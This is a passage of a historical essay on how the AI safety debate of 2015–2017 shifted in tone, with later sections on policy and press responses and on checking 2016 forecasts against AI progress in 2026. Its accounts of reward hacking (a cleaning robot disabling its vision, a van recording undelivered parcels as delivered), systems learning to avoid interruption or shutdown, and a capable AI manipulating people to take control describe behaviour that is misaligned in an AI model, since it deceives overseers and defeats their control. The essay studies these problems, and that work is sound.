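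These comparisons answer the argument that raising alarm does harm by presenting safety as part of building AI well. But they make AI look like a more mature engineering field than it was. Bridge engineers can calculate loads and learn from centuries of collapsed bridges, while nobody in 2015 could calculate whether a machine shared its owner's values. Russell told Quanta that "provably aligned" was "a deliberately provocative statement", since human values might always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped for a proof that a machine with the basics right "cannot be very harmful".

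Russell also proposed a method, inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and works out which behaviour earns the most. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches someone's behaviour and infers what reward that person is seeking. Russell explained on Edge that a household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that she values coffee, but does not come to want any itself.

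The delivery company's program could learn about schools in the same way. Suppose a careful driver always avoids a school when the detour takes 3 minutes, but drives past it when the detour would take 8. The program can infer that avoiding the school is worth between 3 and 8 minutes to her, although nobody wrote schools into its score. This inference is reliable only if she chose well. If she sometimes passes the school because she is late and careless, the program will underestimate how much she cares about avoiding it.

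Russell's new wording left out consciousness, evil intent and dates, which most of the rebuttals had attacked. He also answered the objection that it was too early to act by giving companies a reason to do so before general AI existed. He told Quanta that a domestic robot without a good grasp of human values might cook the cat because the fridge was empty, and that one or two such incidents would stop people buying the robots. In his 2017 slides, he mentioned "strong economic incentives" to align even "subintelligent systems".

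Stuart Russell continued to warn of catastrophe. A lecture summary in Krakovna (2015), *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*, quotes his view that AI needed "a fundamental reorientation", and at ITIF's debate that June he still spoke of a possible "threat to the human race", according to FedScoop. In *Scientific American*, he also answered those, including IBM and Microsoft, who expected humans and machines to coexist by working in teams. He thought this would work only if the machines shared people's goals.

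Russell told Quanta it was unclear whether work on household robots would help align a superintelligence. Systems that behave well might continue to do so as they become more intelligent, or they might need ever more accurate descriptions of human values, and he said, "I don't know the answer yet."

### Dietterich and Horvitz

Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz began more sceptical but came to use similar language. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, published in January, Dietterich (2015) complained of rhetoric that treated AI as "Smartonium" that explodes if enough of it is in one place. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) described the warnings as "dystopian futures" and remarked that new technologies naturally generate "new anxieties".

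They published a longer essay that October, Communications of the ACM's *Rise of Concerns About AI*. They noted that most of the prominent people giving warnings came from outside computer science, and wrote that an intelligence explosion "runs counter to" what is known about the limits of algorithms. They urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks:

- programming errors, including failures in situations nobody foresaw
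- cyberattacks, for instance by someone who tampers with the data a system learns from
- the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", a system that carries out an instruction too literally
- confusion when control passes between a person and a machine
- effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth

The third risk Dietterich and Horvitz described is that a system will carry out an instruction literally, in a way the person did not intend. In their example, a passenger asks a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and the car drives at 125 mph. They wrote that many scenarios of out-of-control superintelligence are "variations on this theme", so they accepted the mechanism behind the more careful warnings of catastrophe but doubted that catastrophe was likely. They wanted systems that can recognize when to stop and "ask for directions". The fourth risk arises when people and machines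 work together, an arrangement Microsoft would soon promote. Dietterich and Horvitz pointed to airline accidents in which pilots took over from an autopilot without understanding what was going on.

The list put nearer problems first, which answered the wrong-priority argument. But Dietterich and Horvitz still wanted computer scientists to investigate the loss of control "via any pathway", however small and distant the risk. They also gave a reason to doubt the first premise of the too-early argument, that only general AI could threaten humanity. An autonomous system in charge of weapons, financial markets or machines that synthesise molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent" to be dangerous. They thus kept the concern about control but dropped the intelligence explosion as the main reason for it.

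### The page of myths

ITIF published a list of AI myths in June 2016. The Future of Life Institute had its own list, *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, aimed partly at the critics and partly at the press. The page has no date, but its reading list includes talks from a 2017 conference. The table gives the page's main answers and the objection or misunderstanding each one addresses.

| Belief | The institute's answer | What it addresses |
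|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI is certain, or certain not to come, this century | Experts disagree; at a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico the median guess was 2045, but some researchers guessed hundreds of years | Too-early argument |
| Only Luddites worry about AI | Leading AI researchers support safety work, and the Puerto Rico audience laughed when Russell mentioned this belief | ITIF's "Luddite" label |
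| The danger is that machines become conscious | A driverless car that hits you does the same damage whether or not it feels anything | Film version |
| The danger is that machines turn evil | People who flood an anthill to build a dam do not hate ants | Film version |
| Machines cannot have goals | A heat-seeking missile has a goal in the only sense that matters to its target | The view of AI as a mere tool |
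| The danger comes from robots | An internet connection is enough, because a very capable system could pay or manipulate people | Film version |
| Machines cannot control people | People control tigers by being smarter, not stronger | Controllability argument |

The institute dropped robots, malice and confident dates from its case, but it described the danger as no smaller. It wrote that if people stop being the smartest beings on the planet, they might also lose control of it. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, had already questioned this view of intelligence in an essay that Bensinger excerpted. Norvig had spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he was fairly sure that a mind a thousand times faster would not have found one either. He called some problems "completely resistant to intelligence". His argument weakens the comparison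 with tigers, though a machine would not have to solve every problem to take control from people.

The institute also asked for less than one might expect from its account of the danger. It compared safety research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. This is a good argument for a modest budget but a weaker one for a large budget, because an insurer promises a known sum after a fire, while nobody knew how much safety a million dollars of research would buy.

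The institute's tone towards its opponents was friendlier than ITIF's had been. It sympathised with Rodney Brooks and other roboticists whom "scaremongering tabloids" had demonised. It wrote that Andrew Ng did care about AI safety, despite what his remark about Mars suggested, and that he prioritised nearer problems because he expected superhuman AI to arrive later. Ng's comments at NIPS in 2015 support this reading.

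### Accidents with a cleaning robot

The five problems that the White House reprinted in October 2016 came from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper by six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They used "accidents" to mean unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and illustrated each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The last column of the table adds the matching fault in the delivery company's driving program.

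| Problem | Cleaning robot | Delivery van |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way | Speeds past pedestrians |
| Avoiding reward hacking | Gets its reward for an office free of messes by disabling its own vision | Records parcels as delivered and leaves them in the van |
| Scalable oversight | Should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone, and cannot ask people about every object | Gets few reports on whether parcels arrived intact |
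| Safe exploration | Tries out ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Tries a short cut over a railway line |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Uses methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous | Learns to brake in summer and then drives on ice |

Side effects and reward hacking arise when designers choose the wrong objective. Oversight is a problem when they have the right objective but checking it is too expensive to do often. Even with a perfect objective, a system that has not learned enough can explore unsafely or fail in situations that differ from its training.

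Amodei and colleagues explained this approach in the introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios such as superintelligent agents with faulty goals, but they argued that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents" and that doing so could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". For the latter point they cited Ernest Davis's article on ethical guidelines for a superintelligence and Neil Lawrence's discussion of Bostrom's book.

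The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" tried to describe risks precisely, as its treatment of side effects shows. A designer can penalize a robot for breaking a vase, but she cannot list everything in an office that it should leave alone. She could instead penalize any change to the room. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for the time it takes to go around the vase and 3 points for any change to the room. It will go around. But if the penalty is based on how the room looked at the start, the robot also loses 3 points when somebody moves a chair, so it will put the chair back if the effort loses it only 1 point.

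A better rule compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. This rule is still imperfect, because doing nothing is a bad idea for a robot that is carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also considered penalizing the robot for having too much influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts off the electricity to a million homes adds very little influence, since the robot can only press it or not. A robot penalized this way might also smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

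Researchers could test such proposals in 2016 without building anything close to general AI, so this work was a direct answer to the argument that it was too early to worry about AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also bears on the argument that raising the alarm would do harm, because Amodei and colleagues thought that accidents could themselves cause "a justified loss of trust in automated systems".

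"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) distinguished its focus on practical problems in modern machine learning from the work of what it called the "Futurist Community", in which it included Bostrom's institute and MIRI. Yet it borrowed from that community. Its concept of reward hacking generalised "wireheading", in which a machine tampers with the source of its reward, and Stuart Armstrong had discussed a version of its vase problem, in which a robot breaks a vase while doing another task, in 2012. The paper mentioned machines that resist shutdown only briefly, as an interesting problem in its own right. It called the risk of large accidents "more difficult to gauge" but considered it prudent to prepare for them.

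Google announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in a blog post by Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper. In the post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems. MIT Technology Review reported that some experts thought speculation about superintelligence was harming the field, and that Google was looking for "a middle way".

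### Did the critics cause the change?

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is the clearest evidence that scepticism changed how researchers wrote, since it cites two sceptics, Davis and Lawrence, for the view that extreme scenarios make discussion imprecise. But both were academics responding to Bostrom's ideas. ITIF's report on myths came out only about two weeks before the paper, and the Stanford and White House reports followed months later, so these institutions can hardly have caused the change.

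The dates also suggest that ITIF did not cause Russell's change. He proposed alignment as the field's new goal more than seven months before ITIF's debate. The open letter he drafted in January 2015 was already so mild that Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called it "not ominous at all". That month the Future of Life Institute's president, Tegmark (2015), wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". Earlier scepticism did matter to Russell, whose November 2014 essay was a reply to sceptics, but he answered them only partly on their own terms and told them they were ignoring the better arguments.

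Some of the technical ideas were much older than the dispute. Russell and Andrew Ng had published the method of inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. It became a foundation for AI safety research, which Ng later compared to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

Progress in machine learning probably did more than any critic to change how safety researchers made their case. In early 2015 DeepMind's researchers reported that a program had taught itself to play Atari games, given only the picture on the screen and the goal of raising the score. Careful versions of the warning had always been about machines that pursue a score, and this program was a working example that was good at it. Amodei and colleagues cited the spread of this technique, called reinforcement learning, as one reason accidents would matter more, along with more complicated environments and greater autonomy.

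MIRI also changed its research for a technical reason. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk from a 2016 conference, presented a new project based on the idea that future general AI might "share many qualities" with present-day machine learning systems. Anyone who believes this has good reason to study present systems, regardless of ITIF's views. The project was still about "highly capable" AI, so MIRI had changed its methods more than its purpose.

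New funding drew more researchers into AI safety. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants, as GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* describes, and about 300 research groups had applied by the end of March 2015. Paul Christiano, one of the six writers of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), had one of these grants, so Musk's donation helped pay for a paper that avoided the talk of demons that had drawn much of the criticism. University researchers also had a reason unrelated to the critics to write about problems such as a robot breaking a vase, because they need problems that they can finish in a few years and that their colleagues will recognise as computer science.

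### What the milder language gained and cost

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) a "landmark", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still used its cleaning robot example to explain how AI systems go wrong. This shows that researchers found the paper's five problems useful, but not that its milder language changed anyone's mind about superintelligence, because a researcher can work on these problems and still reject Bostrom's scenario.

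The field's purpose also became harder to state. The 2021 guide defined AI safety as concerned with the long-term risks of general AI and presented the five problems as its agenda, although Amodei and colleagues had framed them so that they could be discussed without mentioning general AI. The 2024 work introduced the same problems by comparing them with ordinary software safety. Someone who said in 2016 that she worked on AI safety might have meant the long-term risks of general AI or something closer to ordinary software safety.

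Milder language can also hide how much is at stake. Suppose 100,000 cleaning robots each break one $50 vase a year. The damage is $5 million a year, and it would make little sense to spend much more than that to prevent it. Then suppose that a similar fault in some future system has a one in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With about 7.4 billion people alive in 2016, the expected loss is 740,000 lives. A manager who has heard only about the vases may fund the right research but give it far too little money. Amodei and colleagues could answer that nobody could defend the figure of one in 10,000, and that a manager who heard it might fund nothing at all. The response probably varies between managers, and nobody has tested which argument leads to more funding.

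Some critics thought *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) was not concrete enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of its five problems with real cases and looked for aspects of those cases that existing frameworks neglected. The 2016 definition of an accident starts with a designer whose system does something unexpected. That fits a robot that breaks a vase, but it hardly covers a company that expects the harm and sells the product anyway.

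Many people also misread the term "value alignment" to mean that engineers would choose one set of values and install it in every machine. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell replied that nobody he knew of in the field believed in a single universal set. He had already called this reading the "first and most common misunderstanding" of his proposal in his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* is a good example of how to use moderate language without hiding the larger concern. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), Russell began with Facebook, biased algorithms and self-driving cars, showed that their faults came from systems doing what people told them to do instead of what people wanted, and only then explained that a superintelligence would have the same problem. The reviewer thought the book worked because it mentioned the "weird scenarios"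 without dwelling on them.

Russell still used frightening images at times, though he told the journalist Danny Fortson that he would not give an interview until the newspaper agreed not to illustrate it with a Terminator. Fortson found this a little ironic, because in 2017 Russell had helped make *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of palm-sized drones hunt down student protesters. The film was about autonomous weapons, which can be dangerous without superintelligence or plans of their own.

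The Future of Life Institute also returned to stronger language. By late 2025, it was using a banner above its copy of Bensinger's selection to ask visitors to sign a statement against "unsafe superintelligence".

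## What the pushback changed in policy, funding and the press

The critics hoped that governments, newspapers and funders would give less attention to catastrophe. Safety researchers adopted milder language in these years, though mostly for their own reasons. The effect on officials and journalists is harder to establish, and in several cases the best-known rebuttals came too late to have influenced them.

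### Britain's Commons committee

On 12 October 2016, the day *Wired* published Obama's interview, the British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The inquiry had opened in March and received 67 written submissions, including a joint one from Bostrom's institute, the Future of Life Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and others. The committee agreed with the critics that existing AI was narrow. But it also quoted a 2014 article by Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists, who thought that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake ever".

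Most of what the committee wrote about control concerned engineering. Innovate UK, a government agency that funds new technology, told it that "no clear paths exist" for checking systems whose behaviour changes over time. If a delivery company tests its driving program on Monday and the program keeps learning, by Friday its vans are running a program nobody has tested. The committee also mentioned reports that Google DeepMind and Oxford academics were working on a "kill switch", code that would let people interrupt a system repeatedly without it learning to avoid the interruptions. This is close to the problem in the off-switch game.

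The committee thought it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" but wanted careful scrutiny to begin at once. It recommended a standing commission on AI, which would, among other things, advise the government on any rules needed to limit AI's progress. The institutes that study existential risk had suggested a commission like the one that examined the ethics of IVF in the 1980s, and Nesta, an innovation foundation, had made a similar proposal. The case against early regulation came partly from the trade body techUK and a roboticist, who were worried about red tape and British industry rather than talk of superintelligence.

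Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said that AI had some way to go before it resembled *Star Wars*, but that "science fiction is slowly becoming science fact", according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*. The first half of her remark seems consistent with ITIF's view.

### The European Parliament's change of wording

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI on 20 January 2015, days after the open letter on AI research. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, prepared the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016), which gave a stronger warning than the letter. She wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could challenge their ability to control it and "to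 ensure the survival of the species".

The European Parliament's committee softened that warning in its *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January, which said only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term". The full Parliament adopted the milder sentence in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) on 16 February, by more than three votes to one.

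| Subject | Draft, 31 May 2016 | Adopted text, 16 February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass people | Within "a few decades" | "In the long-term" |
| What might follow | A challenge to human control and survival | No such warning |
| Benefits in the longer term | "Virtually unbounded prosperity" | No such promise |
| Human control | Not among the general principles | People must have control "at all times" |
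| Research on risks | Short-term checks to find the "real risks" | Research into possible long-term risks |

Taken together, the rows make it doubtful that the critics won, though the first two alone could give that impression. Parliament also dropped the promise of unbounded prosperity, so it was probably removing optimistic as well as pessimistic speculation. It then asked for more on long-term safety than the draft had, including safety evaluations "in compliance with the precautionary principle", which ITIF opposed.

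Parliament did not follow the wrong-priority argument either. Between January and February it deleted a passage in which the committee worried that robots might take over a large part of human work and suggested examining a tax on them. A legislator who thought jobs mattered more than superintelligence would have kept that passage. The adopted text still describes lower-skilled jobs as vulnerable, but Parliament removed the strongest language on jobs as well as the strongest language on survival.

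The drafts do not show who wanted the milder sentence about superintelligence. Parliament kept the opening passage on Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which Kaja Kallas, a member from Estonia, had proposed deleting, according to Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja KALLAS related to 2015/2103(INL)*.

The resolution was a request to the European Commission for legislation and did not bind any company. The press mostly focused on another part of it, whether robots might one day have their own legal status. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) called it "a great shame" that most reports of the committee's vote led with "personhood", arguing that the proposed code of ethics for roboticists deserved more attention.

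### An American bill and the citations of the Stanford report

In December 2017 members of both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act, one of the first bills in Congress to deal with AI as a whole. The bill, which never became law, would have set up a committee to advise the Commerce Department on investment, jobs, bias and privacy. It defined general AI as a "notional future" system, and its main purposes were all near-term. Five months earlier, Musk had asked the state governors for an agency that would study the companies and then write rules, but the bill's committee would only have given advice. The bill's focus fits the wrong-priority argument, but that argument may not have caused it. The Obama White House had already put jobs ahead of superintelligence, and legislators already knew that voters care about jobs.

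The Stanford panel's influence is easier to trace because other writers cite its report. Grosz and Stone noted that people had asked to translate it into several languages and that AI classes were using it. Finland's prime minister, Juha Sipilä, invited Peter Stone to speak at the announcement of a national AI strategy in February 2017. These examples show that the report had influence, but not that the Finns were interested in its paragraph on the threat to humanity.

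The Stanford panel had little chance to influence the British MPs, whose report was ready for printing on 13 September 2016, twelve days after the panel's came out. The European Parliament cited a study by its own scientific advisers at the start of its resolution, but not Stanford's.

Eric Horvitz and Ethan Fast repeated the Stanford panel's weakest claim in an early citation of its report, writing that public concerns about AI "can translate into regulatory activity with potentially serious repercussions". The panel had given no example of this happening to AI, so readers who did not look up the reference could easily have mistaken a forecast for a finding.

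### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The same article, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016), is the best evidence on how the press covered AI before most of the pushback. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to May 2016 for "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found more than 8,000 paragraphs. Three paid online workers judged whether each paragraph was really about AI, how optimistic it was on a five-point scale, and which hopes or fears it expressed, such as better healthcare or loss of control.

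Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years, yet the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s. For example, a newspaper might print 100 articles on AI in a year, of which 50 are optimistic, 20 are pessimistic and 3 mention loss of control. If it prints 1,000 thirty years later, of which 500 are optimistic, 200 are pessimistic and 100 mention loss of control, the balance of optimism is the same, but about 33 times as many articles mention the fear. Atkinson could have cited the growing share of articles that mentioned loss of control, and his opponents could have cited the larger number of optimistic articles.

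The trend rests on limited data. The workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph even if only one of the three workers saw the fear in it. When they checked this rule on another fear, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were wrongly included. Requiring two workers to agree removed the errors but missed 41 percent of the true cases. So Fast and Horvitz also trained a program to recognise the fear and ran it on Reddit posts, where they found a similar pattern between 2010 and 2015.

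An article can also mention the fear without endorsing it. A journalist who reported ITIF's prize and quoted Atkinson on why Skynet was nowhere near may well have added to the count. The critics may have increased coverage of an idea they wanted people to forget, though nobody has measured this.

The study shows that the critics were responding to something real, but it cannot show whether their pushback worked. Its articles stop in May 2016, just before ITIF's report on myths and months before the Stanford and White House reports. Only ITIF's 2015 debate and its prize fall within the period it covers.

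Opinion polls are less useful. Fast and Horvitz cited a British Science Association poll, which found that one in three people believed AI's rise was a threat to humanity. They wrote that such polls showed more optimism than pessimism but "increasing existential fear". They acknowledged that nobody had repeated these polls over time, so the polls cannot show an increase. The British poll does suggest that a large minority already took the danger seriously when most of the institutions began to reply.

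Later research suggests that any calming effect did not last. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage and more negative feeling after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. It also cites research that found news coverage often stressed AI's benefits and played down its risks. The same newspaper can publish both kinds of coverage, as the *New York Times* did for thirty years.

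### Did alarm dry up the money?

ITIF predicted in 2015 that alarm would make it harder to win support for AI research, and that funding might continue only for work on controlling AI. The second prediction was badly wrong. Corporate investment in AI worldwide, including takeovers, grew more than thirteenfold between 2014 and 2024, to about $250 billion, according to the AI Index, AI100's sister project.

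Atkinson was more concerned about public funding, which also continued. At the start of 2021, Congress passed a law authorising more than $6 billion over five years for AI research and related work. This was only a ceiling, since Congress votes on the actual money each year, but frightened legislators would not have set it so high.

Funding for work on controlling AI stayed small compared with spending on AI research in general. The largest gifts of the period included Musk's $10 million, about $5.5 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy for a centre that Stuart Russell opened at Berkeley in 2016, and $30 million from Open Philanthropy for OpenAI in 2017. These gifts total about $45.5 million over several years, and OpenAI did not spend all of its share on safety. Even the full amount is only about 4 percent of the $1.1 billion that the American government alone was spending on unclassified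 AI research in a single year.

A weaker form of the forecast could still be true, because funding might have grown even faster without the warnings. An investment that grows by 29 percent a year is 12.8 times as large after ten years, compared with 13.8 times at 30 percent. If alarm had lowered the growth rate by one percentage point, companies would have invested about $20 billion less in 2024 than they otherwise would have, and nobody could tell from the actual figures. But Atkinson can't use this possibility as evidence, because the warnings might equally have sped up growth. Some of the people who gave them, including Musk, responded by paying for laboratories to build advanced AI.

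### Why nobody can isolate the effect

Concern about AI kept growing through the years of the pushback, but that does not show that the critics failed. Musk took his warning to more than 30 governors two years after ITIF's debate, and the European Parliament asked for research on long-term risks after the Stanford and White House reports. However, the critics spoke up because the warnings were already prominent. ITIF, for example, gave its prize to Musk and Hawking when they were in the news. Warnings and rebuttals would therefore rise together even if every rebuttal persuaded some readers to worry less.

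Other events, such as AlphaGo's victory over a Go champion in March 2016, may have frightened or impressed people regardless of what ITIF wrote. The match took place between ITIF's prize and its report on myths.

Comparing countries suggests, though weakly, that the pushback did not have a large effect on policy. ITIF was based in Washington, and the Stanford panel claimed some influence on the White House, so a large effect should have made American officials much more dismissive of the warnings than European ones. The difference was modest. The White House thought harmful superintelligence deserved "some attention", the Commons committee quoted Hawking, and the European Parliament asked for research. None of them proposed rules aimed at superintelligence itself.

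Europe went further than the United States in demanding human control and precaution, as one would expect if the critics had some effect in Washington. But the precautionary principle was part of European law long before Bostrom's book appeared. Britain isn't a clean comparison either, because Microsoft and Google DeepMind both gave evidence to MPs.

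## The critics' forecasts compared with AI in 2026

The table lists the critics' forecasts that are definite enough to check against what has happened since. Nobody can isolate the pushback's effect on policy or the press.

| Forecast | Who made it | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy is "more like a century than a decade" away | Atkinson, 2015 | Open, though he was wrong that nobody should debate it |
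| Every AI application needs years of its own construction | Stanford panel, 2016 | Failed for software, held for cars |
| Machines with lasting goals of their own are unlikely soon | Stanford panel, 2016 | Held so far |
| Slowing chips will hold AI back | Atkinson, 2016 | Failed |
| Superintelligence is more than 25 years away | 54 of the 80 fellows in Etzioni's poll, 2016 | Open until 2041 |
| Self-driving transport will soon be commonplace | Stanford panel, 2016 | Failed |
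| People will be lucky to get a machine that can make a sandwich | Atkinson, 2016 | Open |

Atkinson and the Stanford panel underestimated software, and the panel also overestimated self-driving cars.

### A century or a decade

In December 2015, Gizmodo quoted Atkinson as saying that "full autonomy" was "more like a century than a decade" away, but he did not define the term. If he meant a machine that chooses its own aims and runs without human help, none existed a decade later, in December 2025, since people still set the goals of AI systems and ran the computers they used.

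Atkinson's wording is loose, but it rules out some dates. Halfway between 10 and 100 years is 55 years, or 2070. A more generous reading compares ratios, which puts the halfway point at about 32 years, or 2047, because 32 is about three times 10 and about a third of 100. Full autonomy before 2047 would refute him on either reading.

The best-known measurements of progress towards autonomy come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. It then works out the length of task that each model completes with a 50% success rate, which it calls the model's time horizon. A model has a time horizon of four hours if, for example, it succeeds at 80% of tasks that take people one hour, 50% of those that take four hours, and 20% of those that take sixteen.

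In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction two months later lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and said its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

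A model with a four-hour horizon still fails half of the four-hour tasks, which METR chose partly because it could score the results. The time scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in METR's figures was therefore less impressive than it looked, but this problem does not affect the later growth, from half an hour to many hours.

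METR updated its measurements in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

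One likely reason is how companies train these models. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check each answer and reward the correct ones. It is harder to use where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

Results from inside the companies are also more modest than the benchmark suggests. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), in October its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. They still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although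 METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model in the spring.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam bases a sceptical case on this gap. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to score them, whereas real work is messy. When the bar is 80 percent success instead of 50, he writes, the length of task that agents could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. He may be right about the size of the gap, but it doesn't show that progress has stalled, because OpenAI's own figures at least doubled in seven months.

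AI also appears to be speeding up its own development. METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at nearly twice its earlier pace, and plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure. Anthropic's staff mostly used the models as assistants, and METR was told that fully autonomous work was not the main source of research progress. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

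None of this is full autonomy, so it is too early to judge Atkinson's date. But systems that work alone for hours arrived within about a decade, and researchers now disagree about whether full autonomy will take one year or several decades. He was wrong to say the timing should not be debatable.

### One model, many tasks

The Stanford panel wrote that each application of AI "requires years of focused research". This was a fair description in 2016, but it was also a forecast, because the panel used it to explain why progress would stay uneven and why nobody should expect a general-purpose machine soon.

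The forecast failed for software. By 2026 a company could train one large model and use it for programming, mathematics, translation and conversation without building a new system for each. OpenAI's coding agents, for example, wrote code and launched and monitored training runs. Progress was still uneven, as the panel expected, but now the same agents were far better at some of these jobs than at others.

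Breadth of this kind does not make a system general AI. A model can be excellent at tasks where a computer can check the answer and still be poor at work that needs judgment, as METR found with the evaluations that models designed. Whether any system counts as general AI depends partly on how much weight one gives such failures, and people still disagree.

The panel's description still fits cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, first sends human-driven vehicles to map a new city and test its system there, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). It plans to reach Madrid in 2027 and Toronto in 2028.

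The panel did better with its forecast that machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" were unlikely to be developed in the near future. The agents of 2026 pursue goals that people give them, usually for hours or days, and stop when the task is done or somebody ends it. A goal that lasts two days is long by the standards of 2016 but not self-sustaining, so the forecast has held for ten years on its own terms. "Near future" could extend to 2030, the date in the title of the panel's report, and there is no agreed test for intent, so it may never be possible to judge that part of the forecast strictly.

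### Slowing chips

In 2016 Atkinson doubted that AI would advance quickly, partly because growth in chips' processing power was slowing. He repeated the point the following March in a presentation hosted by Bruegel (2017), a think tank in Brussels. On a slide headed "Moore's Law is Not a Law", he noted that speed increases were slowing and quoted Gordon Moore, who had predicted the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as saying that it "can't continue forever".

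Atkinson may have been right about chips, but his conclusion was wrong. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index of what models can do. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it reported that the best score grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Companies could make up for slower chips by buying more of them. According to OpenAI's data, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, so these figures roughly indicate how much computing its researchers use, not what it costs.

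Progress also comes from sources other than more computing power. Infobae reported that METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR found no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the following twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment.

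Chips could still become a limit later. A company that triples its stock of chips every year would have about 59,000 times as many after ten years, and nobody can keep that up for long. If chips are improving slowly when that growth ends, AI progress might slow too. But Atkinson was writing about the pace of AI in his own day, and slower improvement in chips did not hold AI back in the ten years after he wrote.

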